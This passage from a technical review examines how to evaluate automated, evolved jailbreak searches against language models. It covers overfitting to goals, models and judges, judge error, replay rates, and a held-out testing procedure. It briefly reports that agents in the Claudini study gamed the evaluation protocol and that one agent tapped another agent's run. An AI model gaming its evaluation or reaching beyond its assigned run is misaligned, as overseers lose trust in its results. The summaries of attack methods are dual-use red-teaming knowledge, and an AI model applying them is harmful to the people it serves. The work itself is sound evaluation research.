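Precision also depends on how often an attack works. The study's figures imply that the judge passed about 93% of real successes and 25% of failures. The table applies these rates to 100 responses.

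| Real successes | Successes the judge passes | Failures the judge passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 74 | 5 | 94% |
| 50 | 47 | 13 | 79% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 48% |

The precision of 0.91 therefore can't be assumed for a model that is harder for AgenticRed to attack, where a smaller share of the reported successes would be real. The specificity estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only about 52 responses. The judge could plausibly be marking anywhere from 13% to 37% of failed attacks as successes.

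### Other lists and closed models

Yuan and colleagues also tested their system on AdvBench and ClearHarm, and it succeeded on 100% of the goals in both. This is evidence that it doesn't work only on HarmBench's wording. However, a perfect score may also mean that the goals are easy, and it can't distinguish a good attack from a better one. Testing on new goals also can't, by itself, rule out overfitting to the judge.

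On closed models, the success rate ranged from 48% to 100%. The lowest figure is for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the paper's table lists at 48% and its text at 44%. The search had not used these models, but the system queries each new model many times and adapts to the replies instead of using a fixed set of prompts. The tests therefore show that the program transfers to new models, which is what matters for a red-teaming tool, but they don't show that individual prompts transfer.

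AdvReasoning can serve as a reference attack for one of these models. In the February version, AgenticRed's success rate fell from 96% on Llama-2-7B to 60% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AdvReasoning's fell from 60% to 36%. Each attack kept about 60% of its success rate, so AgenticRed's drop probably reflects mostly that Sonnet is harder to attack, rather than overfitting to Llama-2-7B.

### How separate the benchmarks are

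A test on a second list is less informative the more that list resembles the first, and red-teaming benchmarks often borrow from each other. Mazeika and colleagues modeled HarmBench's standard goals on existing collections, including AdvBench. Of the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or a related competition. Chao and colleagues wrote the other 55 themselves and note that many existing lists contain duplicates.

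A language model wrote most of AdvBench. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests by hand, then showed a model five at a time and had it write ten more each round. A list made this way can easily contain many variations on the same few ideas. If so, 50 of its goals provide less evidence than 50 unrelated ones, and a random split will put similar goals on both sides.

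ClearHarm covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, according to *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026). HarmBench has categories for chemical and biological weapons and for computer crime, so although ClearHarm is a new list, the search may already have covered most of its subjects.

Other evidence suggests that the lists differ more than this history implies. *BadEngram* (2026), which trained on AdvBench and tested on HarmBench, compared the wording of the two. It matched each of 40 HarmBench goals with the most similar AdvBench goal, on a scale where 0 means no shared words and 1 means the same words in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.11 and the highest was 0.44. Fifteen of the 40 goals shared no content words with any AdvBench goal.

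This makes copied goals unlikely in that sample, but the comparison measures only shared words. A request to forge a passport and a request to produce counterfeit travel documents share no content words, but an attack that works for one will probably work for the other. The HarmBench goals in the comparison also included types that AdvBench lacks, such as reproducing copyrighted text. AgenticRed used only the standard goals, which HarmBench modeled on lists like AdvBench, so those goals may be more similar to AdvBench than the sample was on average.

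### What GPT-5 already knew

Splitting a benchmark in half keeps the held-out goals out of the search, but they may still be in GPT-5's training data. AdvBench appeared in 2023 and HarmBench in February 2024, and the search used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. HarmBench and JailbreakBench have also published successful attacks on their goals, so the training data could include those too. Nobody has shown that it contains either the goals or the attacks.

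If the model that writes the attacks has already seen the goals, its systems may do better on them than on new requests, but they may do worse if the target has learned to refuse those particular goals.

Some evidence for the second effect comes from guard models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and reports a 57% drop in performance on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the models may have trained on benchmark prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, and the drop alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

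In AgenticRed, the clearest sign of prior knowledge is that the systems GPT-5 wrote repeatedly used techniques from published research. Over ten generations, attack templates appeared ten times, crossover and mutation of prompts ten times, and another known technique eight times. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a failure to explore and attribute it to the research papers in GPT-5's training data.

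The starting archive mattered as well. When Yuan and colleagues removed the adaptation of AdvReasoning from it but left GPT-5 all the tools needed to build it, the search stopped improving after the second generation. By then GPT-5 had already come up with a similar mechanism but couldn't turn it into a strong system. The agents in *Claudini* also did much worse without their starting library.

Yuan and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5, but it barely improved on the archive. They point out that the systems it wrote made less use of ideas from the literature. DeepSeek-R1 may also be worse at writing such programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge.

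Relying on known techniques is not overfitting in itself. A technique from a paper can't have adapted to the 100 goals in this search, which may help explain why success on the held-out half rose as the search progressed. But researchers developed and compared many of these techniques on AdvBench and HarmBench, often with similar judges, and the ones that scored well there became widely known. GPT-5 started from techniques that had already been selected this way. Both halves of HarmBench belong to this research tradition, so a random split can't measure how much of the success depends on it.

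The convergence also limits what a developer can learn from a high score. As success against Llama-2-7B rose, the prompts became more alike, so a system could succeed on nearly every goal while testing only a few weaknesses. Including prompt variety in the fitness score kept the prompts more varied, but the success rate rose only marginally above the first generation's. Rejecting systems whose prompts were too similar had much the same result. Yuan and colleagues did not see this trade-off against Llama-3-8B, where the starting systems already did better.

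## RedDarwin and AutoRISE, tested on new requests and new models

AgenticRed adapts to each new model while it attacks, so its success on closed models can't show how closely an attack fits the models it evolved on. RedDarwin and AutoRISE test this better because they froze what their searches had produced and ran it on models the searches had not used. They also tested those models with attacks that the searches had not evolved.

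### Revising 47 published attacks

Ma and colleagues turned 47 published attack methods into programs that an agent could run and edit. The agent, which used the Kimi K3 model, revised each one, combined pairs of attacks into 15 new ones, and wrote ten more without a specific attack as a starting point. It could read the full record of every run, including the failures. On average, it made 156 model calls per attack and took about seven hours, including pauses.

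The development score was the average success rate on 50 AdvBench goals against four models: Qwen3.7-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna. Revision raised the mean score of the 47 attacks from 18.8% to 47.3%, and 44 of them improved. Each score is based on 200 replies, so its margin of error is a few points. Only four of the 44 attacks gained less than five points, so sampling error doesn't explain most of the improvement on these goals and models.

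The gains varied widely across models. The mean success rate rose only from 5% to 13% on GPT-5.6-Luna, but from 23% to 59% on the other three models. Because the search used the average of the four models, an attack could score highly without working on all of them. One of the ten new attacks succeeded on every goal against three of the models and on none against GPT-5.6-Luna, for an average of 75%.

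### Less fitting to the goals than to the models

Ma and colleagues then tested 16 of the frozen attacks on 50 goals from StrongREJECT, using the same four models and three new ones (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemini-3.8-Flash and MiniMax-M3). They chose the attacks by development score alone, taking the top five originals, top five revisions, top three combinations and top three new attacks. The five originals can serve as reference attacks.

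The averages below come from the published scores of the individual attacks on each model, in percent.

| Attacks | AdvBench goals, four old models | New goals, four old models | New goals, three new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 originals (reference) | 50.2 | 39.2 | 37.5 |
| 5 revisions | 85.1 | 78.9 | 66.1 |
| 3 combinations | 97.7 | 95.2 | 71.6 |
| 3 new attacks | 97.2 | 85.0 | 55.1 |
| All 11 evolved attacks | 91.8 | 85.0 | 64.6 |

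With the same models but new goals, the evolved attacks lost 6.8 points and the reference attacks lost 11.0. The new goals were apparently harder for attacks in general, which would explain the evolved attacks' loss. On new models, the evolved attacks lost another 20.4 points, but the reference attacks lost only another 1.7. This suggests that the evolved attacks had overfitted the 50 goals very little and the four models rather more.

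The test includes both the original and a revised version of one attack, Puzzler. On new goals with the old models, the original fell from 54% to 26% and the revision from 85.5% to 74%. This comparison also gives no sign that evolution had fitted the attack to the AdvBench goals.

The scores of the three attacks developed without an assigned parent fell the most on new models. One of them, CensureCite, scored 96.5% in development but 12% on Gemini. This may be because the other attacks kept the main mechanisms of published methods that had usually worked on other models, while these three had worked only on the four development models. Three attacks are too few to be sure.

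### How firm is the result for goals?

The evolved attacks' scores may have dropped less on the new goals partly because of a ceiling effect. If the new goals are slightly harder, an attack that easily succeeded on the old ones may still succeed on nearly all of them, while a weaker attack fails on many more than before.

Using odds, the number of successes per failure, changes the comparison. On the new goals, the evolved attacks' odds fell by about half, from 11.2 to 5.7, while the reference attacks' odds fell by about a third, from 1.0 to 0.6. The evolved attacks lost more by this measure, so the data can't rule out some fitting to the goals.

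The reference attacks may also be overfitted to AdvBench, since researchers developed many published attacks using it. If so, their 11-point drop overstates how much harder the new goals are, and some overfitting in the evolved attacks could go unnoticed.

Selection bias, however, matters little here. The development scores of the 47 originals have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and each score has about 3 points of noise, so picking the top five should have inflated their average by only about one point. The combinations and new attacks in the test all scored at least 96% in development, so luck could have added little to their scores.

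*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) studies a related problem and supports the conclusion that attacks carry over well to new goals. Its algorithm learns which attacks from a fixed set work best. When it learned from requests on different subjects from those in the test, the average success rate changed by at most about 6%.

*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only ten requests in each search. It gave each attack a single score that combined success rate with the fluency of the target's replies, where higher is better. Against the same three target models, the evolved attacks averaged 0.62 on the requests used in the search and 0.71 on unseen requests. However, the second figure is for groups of attacks, counting only the best attack in the group for each request. The score for CodeAttack, which was not evolved, also rose, from 0.42 to 0.48. The evolved attacks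 had the best score in 15 of 18 comparisons on the search requests and in four of six on unseen ones, where both losses were on GPT-4.1-Nano. With one of the two request lists, they had been slightly ahead of CodeAttack on that model during the search (0.60 to 0.58) but fell behind on unseen requests (0.55 to 0.61). This may be a sign of mild fitting to the search requests, though the differences are small.

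### How firm is the result for models?

The evidence that RedDarwin's attacks fitted their target models comes from only three new models. The next table gives each model's average success rate on the StrongREJECT goals, again from the published scores.

| Model | Used in the search | Reference attacks | Evolved attacks | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Yes | 44.0% | 93.1% | 49.1 |
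| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 27.6% | 93.6% | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 63.6% | 77.1% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Yes | 21.6% | 76.2% | 54.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No | 26.8% | 60.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | No | 46.0% | 45.5% | −0.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | No | 39.6% | 87.5% | 47.9 |

The evolved attacks did about as well on MiniMax-M3 as on the models they had evolved against, but on Gemini they were no better than the reference attacks. Their lead over the reference attacks also varied a lot among the models they had evolved against, and was only 13.5 points on DeepSeek.

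The average lead was 45.8 points on the four old models and 27.2 on the three new ones. If we treat the models as random draws from a larger group, the difference of 18.6 points has a standard error of about 18. A different choice of three new models could easily have erased or doubled the difference.

The result also depends heavily on one reference attack, LASH, whose average success rate was 44.0% on the old models and 71.3% on the new ones, with the same goals. The other four reference attacks fell from 38.0% to 29.0%, keeping 76% of their success rate, the same share as the evolved attacks. The evolved attacks still lost more percentage points, but without LASH, the evidence that they were fitted to the old models is much weaker.

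The individual results do show that a development score is a poor guide to which attack will work best on a new model. RACE 2.0 had the second-lowest development score of the 11 evolved attacks, at 78%, but the highest success rate on Gemini, at 84%. Ma and colleagues conclude that many attacks are worth keeping, because one that ranks low in development may be the most useful on another model.

### The same judge throughout

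As in AgenticRed, one judge both guided the search and scored the results. The judge was an earlier release of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was also one of the target models.

Two people independently rated 100 replies from the experiments and agreed with the judge on 95 and 96 of them. The judge counted 47 replies as successes, while the two people counted 42 and 45. The judge therefore overcounted successes slightly, but errors of this size can't explain a lead of 30 or 40 points.

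A more serious problem would be a judge that makes more mistakes on some models or attacks than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack has a true success rate of 50% on two models. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. They also mention that judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for a harmful reply.

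The 100 replies came from both original and evolved attacks, but Ma and colleagues report agreement only for the whole sample and for each list of goals. Their check can't show whether the judge scored evolved attacks more generously than original ones, or MiniMax-M3's replies more generously than Gemini's.

### Ten tries with feedback

In a separate test, coding agents could choose from RedDarwin's attacks, change them, and react to the target's replies. With up to ten tries per goal, an agent succeeded on all 50 StrongREJECT goals against GPT-5.6-Sol, on 92% against Claude Sonnet 5, and on 80% against Gemini.

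These results show what an agent can do with the collection, but they are not evidence that the frozen attacks carry over to new models, since the agent could rewrite them. The agent also kept track of which attacks had worked on earlier goals in the test, which helped it with later ones. GPT-5.6-Sol belongs to the same family as one of the development models, and Ma and colleagues say that weaknesses shared within the family may partly explain the perfect score.

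A smaller comparison on Gemini used 20 goals and gave an agent based on Kimi K3 ten tries at each. The agent succeeded on 25% of the goals without any attacks from the collection, 50% with only the originals, and 75% with both the original and evolved attacks. The last difference is only five goals, but the evolved attacks may have helped, even though those in the earlier test were no better than the reference attacks on average. The agent needed only one working attack per goal, so a larger and more varied collection could help even if its attacks were no better on average.

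### Why AutoRISE's drop does not prove overfitting

*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) cites several studies of attacks on image classifiers. Attacks built with full access to one model almost always had lower success rates on models the attacker could not fully access, which the paper takes as a sign that they may overfit to the first model. But a drop can have other causes, and AutoRISE shows why interpreting it requires a reference attack.

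In AutoRISE, an agent edits a single program that writes attack prompts. The program writes its own requests in eight broad categories, such as weapons or privacy, rather than using a fixed list, so it can't overfit to 50 particular requests. But it could raise its score by drifting toward milder requests that models answer more readily. Lists written by people can also include mild requests. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in a published benchmark and found only one where answering would clearly break the provider's policy.

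Gautam and colleagues tried to design a score that prevents overfitting to a single technique. The success rate makes up 60% of the score, and variety among the prompts, novelty compared with recent cycles, coverage of the categories and coverage of the target models make up 10% each. Model coverage requires only one success on each model, so it does little to reward attacks that work equally well on all of them.

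Gautam and colleagues ran the search for 36 cycles against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3. They selected 200 of the 579 successful prompts, mainly by how harmful the replies were, and sent those 200 unchanged to 11 models. They compared the results with those from several existing collections of prompts. The table gives averages for the four models used in the search and for the five new models in their main comparison.

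| Prompts | Four old models | Five new models | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRISE | 80.5% | 40.0% | 50% |
| WildJailbreak | 44.2% | 22.3% | 50% |
| JBDistill | 40.5% | 23.0% | 57% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 27.5% | 13.6% | 49% |

The success rates of AutoRISE and WildJailbreak both fell by half on the new models, most likely because these models are harder to attack. On GPT-5.2, for example, none of the existing collections succeeded more than 1.4% of the time. Overfitting to the four old models is an unlikely explanation for WildJailbreak's drop, because it draws on attacks that people had used in practice and nobody had tuned it on those models for the comparison.

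JBDistill is less suitable as a reference, because a reference attack works best if it has no special connection to either AutoRISE's old models or its new ones. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used a small group of development models to generate and select the prompts. If these models resemble AutoRISE's old models more than its new ones, JBDistill's own drop may include some overfitting.

Losing equal shares of their successes doesn't rule out overfitting, either. AutoRISE's lead over WildJailbreak shrank from 36 to 18 percentage points. AutoRISE's odds of success fell by a factor of about 6, and WildJailbreak's by a factor of about 3. Which measure is right depends on how the new models resist attacks. If they block a random half of all successful prompts, we would expect equal shares without overfitting. If they make success harder by a similar amount for every prompt, odds are the better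 measure, and AutoRISE lost more than WildJailbreak.

The results for individual models give a clearer picture. The last column is for a second AutoRISE run, which used two harder models.

| New model | WildJailbreak | AutoRISE, first run | AutoRISE, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 33.4% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 11.8% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
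| Grok 4 | 28.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 22.3% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The prompts from the first run did best on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of one of the models in the search. On Phi-4-mini and Kimi-K2.5, they still succeeded about twice as often as WildJailbreak. They beat WildJailbreak on Grok 3 (86% to 52%) but did worse than it on Grok 4, so at least part of their success on Grok 3 was specific to that version.

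Gautam and colleagues say the first run favors models from the same families as those in the search. They cite the high score on GPT-4.1-mini and the low scores on Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4, which they describe as models from other families. But Grok 3 was one of the four models in the search, so the low score on Grok 4 counts against this explanation.

Two of the three judges, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also target models in the search, and the third, GPT-5.2, was one of the new models. Chouldechova and colleagues point to research showing that models can favor their own output when they act as judges. AutoRISE counted a success only if at least two judges agreed, which should limit the effect of any one judge's bias. On 1,100 replies with human labels, about 91% of the successes the judges reported matched those labels. Gautam and colleagues don't give separate figures for each target model.

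### A search against two harder models

The second run used GPT-5.4 and o4-mini and gave the agent 150 cycles instead of 36. The resulting 200 prompts had an average success rate of 19.5% on these two models and 35.7% on the five new ones, so the generalization gap was negative.

The gap also depends on how easy the models are to attack, so a negative gap doesn't rule out overfitting and a positive one doesn't prove it. WildJailbreak succeeded only 3.2% of the time on AutoRISE's own two models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, but 22.3% on the five new ones, so most of the new models were much easier to attack. AutoRISE's success rate was about six times WildJailbreak's on its own models and only 1.6 times on the new ones, though its lead in percentage points was similar, at 16 and 13.

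More surprisingly, the second run's prompts worked about equally well on other models. Their success rates on Phi-4-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4 were all between 40% and 45%, while the first run's ranged from 21% to 65%. On the four models from the first run, which were also new to the second run, its prompts' success rates ranged from 40.5% to 52%.

Gautam and colleagues call this "generalization-via-difficulty". In the first run, the program's starting techniques worked well enough, and 90% of the successful prompts used three of them. Against the two harder models, those techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time, so the agent had to find new ones, two of which account for 97% of the successful prompts. Gautam and colleagues think that strong safeguards block shortcuts that work on only one model family, leaving weaknesses that most models share.

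The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Gautam and colleagues ran each search only once, and the second lasted about four times as long, so the difficulty of the models was not the only difference. The prompts from the second run also had little success on GPT-5.2, even though that model is closely related to GPT-5.4. Since nearly all of these prompts used one of two techniques, the even success rates may mean that one technique works on most models and the other on few. They don't report how well each technique worked on the new models.

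Another experiment varied how much of the program the agent could change. Each of three versions ran for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. In the last 13 cycles, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add techniques written as text, and 79% when it could change anything in the program. More freedom helped the search find higher scores, but it also gives the agent more ways to fit a particular model. These are all development scores on one model, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain would carry over.

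### Prompts that worked once

Gautam and colleagues also reran the prompts collected in the second search on the models it had used. Each prompt had succeeded once during the search, but only about 29% succeeded again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. The researchers call this percentage the replay rate.

The goals, models and judges had not changed, so overfitting to any of them can't explain the difference. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Keeping only the prompts that succeeded favors the lucky ones, which is selection bias applied to single prompts.

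Suppose a search tries 1,000 different prompts once each. 100 of them are good and succeed half the time, while the other 900 succeed only 1% of the time. On average, 50 of the good prompts and nine of the others succeed, so the search keeps 59. All 59 succeeded in the search, but their true average success rate is about 43%, so only about 25 would succeed on a second try.

More generally, if p is the probability that a prompt succeeds on one try, the expected replay rate is

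$$\text{replay rate} = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

where E means the average over all the prompts that the search tried. In the example, the average of p is 0.059 and the average of p² is about 0.025, which gives 43% again. If every prompt had the same success probability, the replay rate would equal that probability, and keeping the successful prompts would not have improved anything. The replay rate therefore has to be compared with the success rate of all the prompts tried. In the example, 43% is much higher than 5.9%, so the selection did find better prompts.

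The replay rates may also explain the low averages on the two development models (12.2% on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini). With those replay rates, the averages would be about 12% and 26% if about 40% of the prompts had first succeeded on GPT-5.4 and the rest on o4-mini, and hardly any worked on the other model.

A plain request can succeed by luck if repeated often enough. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Llama 2. With one try per request, a judge following StrongREJECT's criteria counted no successes. With 100 tries, it counted at least one success for half of the requests, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. A search that kept every success would also keep these requests, most of which would probably fail on the next try.

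Repeating a plain request is therefore a useful reference attack for any method that makes many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks. With 50 tries per request and a setting that made the replies more random, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% with about as many tries, and most stayed below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

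Some of the failures on a second try could come from the judges instead of the target model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured both sources of noise for another attack. Between full runs with different random seeds, the attack's successes and failures on the same goals had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical results. Two sets of gradings of the same replies had a correlation of 0.93. Most of the variation therefore came from the attack, which fits Gautam and colleagues' view that randomness in the target's replies explains the low replay rates.

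The average over all 200 prompts is much more stable than the result for any one of them, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points across three reruns on the harder models. A developer can use such a collection to compare two models, but one success is weak evidence that a prompt will work again. That evidence is weakest when successes are rare. The first run's prompts succeeded 80.5% of the time when Gautam and colleagues retested them on the run's four development models, so luck can have played only a small part in their selection.

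## How to run and read an evolved red-teaming test

Developers can use evolved attacks to show that a model has a weakness, to estimate how robust it is, to compare attacks or defenses, and to produce training data for a defense. Overfitting does no harm if the aim is only to show a weakness, but it distorts the other three uses in different ways.

### One confirmed success shows a weakness

A harmful answer from a model shows a real weakness, no matter how many candidates the search tried or how closely the attack fits that one request. A test meant only to show weaknesses therefore doesn't need held-out goals. *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used none when it tested EvoSynth, a system that evolves attack programs for one goal at a time. EvoSynth sends the target at most 180 queries per goal and stops at the first success. On HarmBench's standard goals,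 it succeeded 95.9% of the time on average across seven models, with a low of 85.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The success has to be real, and with up to 180 queries per goal, a judge has many chances to make a mistake. EvoSynth counts a reply as a success only if it fully complies with the request, and three language models vote on each reply. Five people also rated 1,500 attacks and the replies to them, and their average scores correlated with the judges' decisions at more than 0.85. A correlation across the whole sample doesn't confirm any single success, so someone should still read the reply.

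EvoSynth's reuse figures are weaker evidence of transfer. The system used about half of its programs on at least 45% of the goals, and a fifth on more than 80%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the programs transfer well. But the figures count how often the system chose a program, not how often the program succeeded, and the search had access to all the goals. Testing transfer would require freezing a program and running it on new goals.

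### Robustness, comparisons and training data

An overfitted attack can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of the 50 goals it evolved on and 60% of new ones. The 90% makes the model look weaker than it is. If the developer then runs the same attack on the next model and gets 20%, that model may look much safer. But a new search against it might reach 70%, in which case the old attack got only 20% mostly because it was fitted to the old model.

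When attacks are compared, overfitting favors the one that was tuned more on the test data. *Claudini* warns against comparing a new attack with older ones at their default settings, because tuning alone can improve an old attack substantially. Overfitting also skews comparisons between defenses, by making the defense that the attack evolved against look weaker. If an attack evolved against guard A succeeds 60% of the time against A and 30% against guard B, B may be no stronger than A. It is fairer to run a separate search against each guard with the same budget.

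The two numbers also have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison fair. Comparing one attack's success in a single try with another's in the best of 50 tries has the same flaw.

When the attacks are used as training data, the main danger is a lack of variety. An attack that works on only one model is still useful for training that model, because it exposes a real weakness. But if 90% of the attacks use the same three techniques, as in AutoRISE's first run, a defense can do well in training by recognizing those three and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

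### Real attackers overfit too

One objection is that real attackers don't need their attacks to generalize. Someone who wants one answer from one model needs only an attack that gets that answer, so the development score might seem to be the right measure of the danger.

The objection is partly right, but it calls for a different measurement. If an attacker can run their own search, the developer should measure how often a whole search succeeds when it starts on a new goal with a realistic budget. EvoSynth's 95.9% is close to such a figure, although the system carries programs over from one goal to the next. The development score of a single attack evolved on 50 goals at once doesn't measure this, because the attacker's own request probably isn't among the 50. Someone who copies a published attack also needs it to work on new goals.

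Fitting the judge doesn't help a real attacker, because a harmless reply is useless to them even if a judge mistakes it for a harmful one. Selection bias doesn't help either, because a lucky score in the search doesn't make an attack work more often.

Real attackers also face obstacles that a test may leave out. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming. A search that makes thousands of queries without interruption may therefore overstate what an outsider could do.

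### A procedure with numbers

Before starting, the developer should write down what counts as success, which requests the result should cover, and what access and resources the attacker has. These are the three parts of what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model. Suppose the developer then has 600 goals, with 20 in each of 30 topics, and six target models. A reasonable test would go as follows:

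1. Split the goals by topic, with 5 topics (100 goals) for the search, 5 (100 goals) for validation and 20 (400 goals) for the test. A random split would put near-duplicates on both sides.
2. Use three of the models in the search and hold out the other three. Hold out a judge as well, as HarmBench's rules require, and have people label a few hundred replies, including some that the judge counted as failures.
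3. Run the search several times with a fixed budget, and keep the runs apart. In *Claudini*, a GPT-5.5 agent noticed a Claude agent's run on the same machines and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers had to stop the run and go back to an earlier point.
4. Rerun the ten best candidates on the validation goals with new random seeds, and choose the winner there.
5. Freeze the winner, including its code, its settings and the version of every model it calls. A system that adapts to each target may keep adapting, but only within a fixed number of queries.
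6. Run the winner on the test goals once. If the result leads to any change in the attack, those goals become validation data and the next version needs new ones.
7. Run a reference attack on both the development and the test data, with the same number of tries. Do the same with the unmodified requests.
8. Repeat each attempt five times. Report the success rate per try and the share of goals with at least one success.
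9. Report the development score, the held-out score for each model, and the number of candidates tried, including the discarded ones.

Selection bias among ten candidates could still add about 6 points to the validation score in step 4, so that score is not the final result. RedDarwin's results showed that three held-out models are too few for a reliable average, so step 9 requires each model's score.

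The next table shows how precise a measured success rate of 80% is with one try per goal. The last column gives the smallest difference between two attacks, in percentage points, that chance alone would rarely produce if each attack were tested on a separate sample of goals. Testing both attacks on the same goals usually makes smaller differences detectable.

| Test goals | Standard error | 95% range | Difference needed |
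|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69–91% | 16 |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74–86% | 8 |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 76–84% | 6 |

The full test produces 36,000 replies (400 goals, five tries, six models, and three sets of prompts). A developer who can't afford that should cut the number of tries before the number of goals. Repeating an attempt averages out the randomness in the target's replies, but it can't show how the attack would do on other goals. With b for the variance between goals, w for the average variance between tries at the same goal, n goals and m tries, the standard error is

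$$\sqrt{\frac{b + w/m}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 80%, the variance between goals (b) and the variance between tries at the same goal (w) add up to 0.16. If each is 0.08, five tries at each of 50 goals give a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. One try at each of 250 goals uses the same number of queries and gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

These figures hold only if the goals are independent, but goals on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between two goals in a topic is 0.1, the 400 test goals in 20 topics give about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.0 to 3.4 points. It is therefore better to spread the same number of goals over more topics.

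Testing more goals doesn't correct a judge's mistakes, which can be far larger than the sampling error. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared a specially trained classifier with three general language models as judges. Of the replies that the classifier counted as successes, 83.5% were real, and it caught 97.4% of the real successes. The language models were about as precise, at 81 to 94%, but caught only 6 to 65% of the real successes. For every 100 real successes, the classifier would therefore report about 117, and the language models about 6 to 80. The paper recommends measuring both rates on human-labeled replies and publishing them with the success rate.

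### Eight goals for training and 39 for testing

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, kept training and test goals cleanly separate when they trained a language model to write attack prompts. They took 48 requests about weapons, explosives and drugs from earlier work and dropped one that even a target with weakened refusals could not answer well. They randomly assigned 8 of the other 47 to training and 39 to testing.

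Their method, Curriculum of Models (CoM), trains the attacker against gradually stricter versions of the target. They compared it with an older method, PRBO, and with direct training against the original target. Each method had three training runs per target, and each run made 256 attempts per goal against the original target. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt on the 39 held-out goals.

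| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| CoM | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Direct training | 7.0% | 56.4% |

CoM and PRBO clearly learned something that carries over to new requests. Doing three runs was also useful. Two of the direct training runs against Gemma had almost no success, so the third must have reached about 21% to give an average of 7%. With a single run, the researchers could have reported a success rate near zero or one of about 21%.

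The 256 attempts per goal remove most of the noise from the target's randomness, but there are still only 39 goals. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error could be as high as 8 points, so the differences between the three methods on GPT-OSS-120B are probably too small to rank them.

The best method also depended on what the attacker was for. When Burzyński and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of several difficult requests, CoM had a higher success rate than PRBO in all 12 comparisons. When they trained one attacker on eight requests together, PRBO did better on both targets. These results favor CoM for showing a weakness on one difficult request and PRBO for building an attacker that handles new requests.

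The split is less demanding than one by topic. All 47 goals come from the same narrow field, so the test covers new requests but hardly any new subjects. The main results also had no held-out judge, since GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two targets, scored both training and testing. When Burzyński and colleagues had other models rescore a sample, different judges agreed on 77.7 to 89.6% of the verdicts, and two passes by GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.9%. The other judges tended to score GPT-OSS-120B's replies lower than it did.

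### Defenses tuned to a fixed set of attacks

Defenses can overfit as well. If a developer tunes a filter on a fixed list of 1,000 known attacks until it blocks 990, those attacks are its fitness cases, and the filter may have learned little more than their wording. The 99% is a development score, whether people wrote the attacks or a search evolved them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks adapted to each defense got past all 12 published defenses tested, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

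*Claudini* proposes turning some benchmarks into research environments. Each benchmark would supply the goals, targets, computing budget and scoring program, and agents would use them to search for new attacks instead of replaying old ones. A rising score would still be a sign that the benchmark was becoming less useful as a test, but the search would also produce new attack algorithms for others to study.

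This would make it harder to tune a defense to a known list, but the search could still overfit. The agents in *Claudini* gamed the protocol once they ran out of legitimate improvements, so a research environment would need hidden goals and fresh random seeds for the final score. If a defense survives, that shows only that it withstood that particular search with that budget. Even if the resulting attack fails on all 50 test goals, its true success rate could be as high as 6%.

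### Toward a standard attack

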